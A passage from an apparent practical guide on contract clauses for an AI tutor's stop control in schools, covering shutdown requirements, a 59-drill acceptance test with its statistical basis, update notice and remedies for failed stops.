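3. The chat window stays open and shows a message that the school has approved. The pupil can still ask for an adult, and alerts still reach the safeguarding lead.
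4. The supplier preserves the conversation, including any unfinished reply, for at least 30 days, or longer if the school asks. The log records who stopped the tutor, when, and which version was running.
5. The tutor stays off until the head, or someone the head has named for this purpose, restarts it. Reloading the page, logging in again or installing an update does not restart it.
6. If the tutor loses contact with the stop control for ten seconds, it stops by itself and shows the same message. If the supplier's control is unavailable, the school can block the tutor through its own login system, and the block takes effect within one minute.

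The five-second limit is based on how much pupils would see in that time. If each of 30 pupils gets one message a minute, the class receives two or three more messages in five seconds, compared with 30 in a full minute. The limit applies to what appears on the screen because text may still reach pupils after the model has stopped writing.

The fifth point lets the head delegate the decision to restart. Few teachers would stop one pupil's chat because the pupil was messing about if they then had to find the head to turn it back on, so she might let class teachers lift the stops they make for ordinary classroom reasons. She would still decide herself after a fault or a safeguarding concern.

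A broken connection can block the stop command. The supplier can guard against this by having the stop control send a short signal every few seconds and making the tutor behave as if someone had pressed stop when the signals cease. The pupil's device also has to store the approved message in advance, or a pupil in distress whose connection drops will see a browser error.

With this protection, the tutor will sometimes shut down needlessly. If the stop control is available 99.9% of the time and a school teaches for 1,100 hours a year, pupils will lose about 1.1 hours a year, or roughly one lesson. That seems acceptable for a tutor that pupils can do without for an hour, but an exam board might prefer its marking system to finish the current script and hold the marks.

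The same six headings work for the other two cases, with different contents. For the marking system, the clause would first require a block on releasing marks. For the office agent, it would cover the mail account and the queue, and the mail server's log would record any message sent after the time limit.

### An acceptance test with 59 drills

The EU clauses call for tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For the tutor's stop, the threshold might be a failure rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. By the same sampling rule, showing that the stop meets this threshold takes about 3/0.05 = 60 drills in a row without a failure. The exact number is 59, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. At five minutes each, 59 drills take about five hours.

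The result sets only an upper limit of one failure in 20, and the true rate may be far lower. A teacher would still be right to find one in 20 alarming. Supporting a limit of 1% takes 299 drills without a failure, or about 25 hours. A supplier could run most of those automatically overnight, and school staff could do the 59 drills by hand.

Fifty-nine presses on one laptop in an empty classroom would be a poor test. Software faults often depend on the situation, so a stop that works perfectly for one device may fail every time a pupil uses two. The drills should cover the situations in which the school will need the stop:

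| Situation | Drills |
|---|---|
| One pupil in an ordinary chat | 10 |
| A class of 30 chatting at once | 15 |
| A pupil logged in on two devices | 8 |
| The model halfway through a long answer | 8 |
| A test account that has just triggered a safeguarding alert | 6 |
| A weak or broken connection | 6 |
| The supplier's control unavailable, so the school uses its own block | 6 |
| Total | 59 |

The 5% limit applies to this mix as a whole. Six drills with a broken connection, all without a failure, rule out only a failure rate above about 39% in that situation. Six drills would still expose a fault that occurs every time, and a school worried about its wireless network could run more of them.

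Teachers should press the stop button themselves, including one who has never seen the screen before, because a supplier's engineer already knows where it is. Staff should use test accounts and tell the safeguarding lead which alerts are part of the drill. A drill passes only if the stop meets every point of the clause that applies: the time limit on every screen, the right message, a complete log entry, a working alert, and no restart after a reload. The tester should also record the actual times, because a stop that always takes one second leaves more room for delays on a busy day than one that usually takes 4.9.

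Everyone must agree on the rule before the test starts. If a supplier could keep retrying after each failure, a stop that failed 5% of the time would still have a 63% chance of passing the test at least once in 20 attempts. After a failure, the supplier should therefore find the cause, fix it and start again from zero, with a limit of two or three attempts.

The rule can reject a fairly good product, since a stop that fails 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing all 59 drills. The parties could instead agree on 93 drills with one failure allowed, which supports the same 5% limit and raises that product's chance of passing to 76%. I would keep the stricter version for the tutor, because a school has little reason to accept a stop button after watching it fail unless the supplier can explain the failure and has repaired it.

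These drills test only the control. The teacher knows she is about to press the button, so the result doesn't show whether she would notice a fault in a real lesson. The planted faults described earlier test that.

### Updates and remedies

An update can break a stop control that recently passed its drills, so the contract should require notice of any change to the model, its instructions, the login system or the stop control, whether or not the supplier considers the change a substantial modification. Five school days' notice would be reasonable, with same-day notice for urgent security repairs.

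Repeating all 59 drills by hand after a weekly update would take five hours a week, which no school would keep up. The supplier could instead run the full set automatically after every update and send the results, while staff do one drill for each of the seven situations, which takes 35 minutes. Staff would repeat the full set by hand only after a change to the stop control or the login system. If nothing has changed, staff could still do the seven drills once a term, partly so that new teachers learn where the button is.

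Remedies need numbers as well. Many software contracts offer a credit against the next bill when a service falls short. If the tutor costs £6,000 a year and a failed stop earns a credit of 5% of one month's fee, the supplier loses £25. This is unlikely to change its priorities. For the tutor, an illustrative remedy might be:

- If the tutor fails the acceptance test, the school owes nothing until it passes. After a third failed attempt, the school can cancel and get back anything it has paid.
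- If a stop fails during a lesson, or in a later drill, the tutor goes off for the whole school and the fees stop. The supplier preserves the log and explains the cause within three working days.
- The tutor returns only after a clean set of 59 drills and the head's decision to restart it.
- After two failed stops in a year, the school can leave without penalty and take its records with it.

Under the sixth point of the clause, a broken connection should stop the tutor, so a school's faulty wireless network is no excuse for a tutor that keeps running. This answers a supplier who might object that it would lose money whenever the network failed.

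A small school may be unable to negotiate any of this with a large supplier. A group of 50 schools, or a local authority buying for them, has a better chance, and could share the 59 drills so that each school did only the seven. A school buying alone can still run those seven during a free trial, before it signs.
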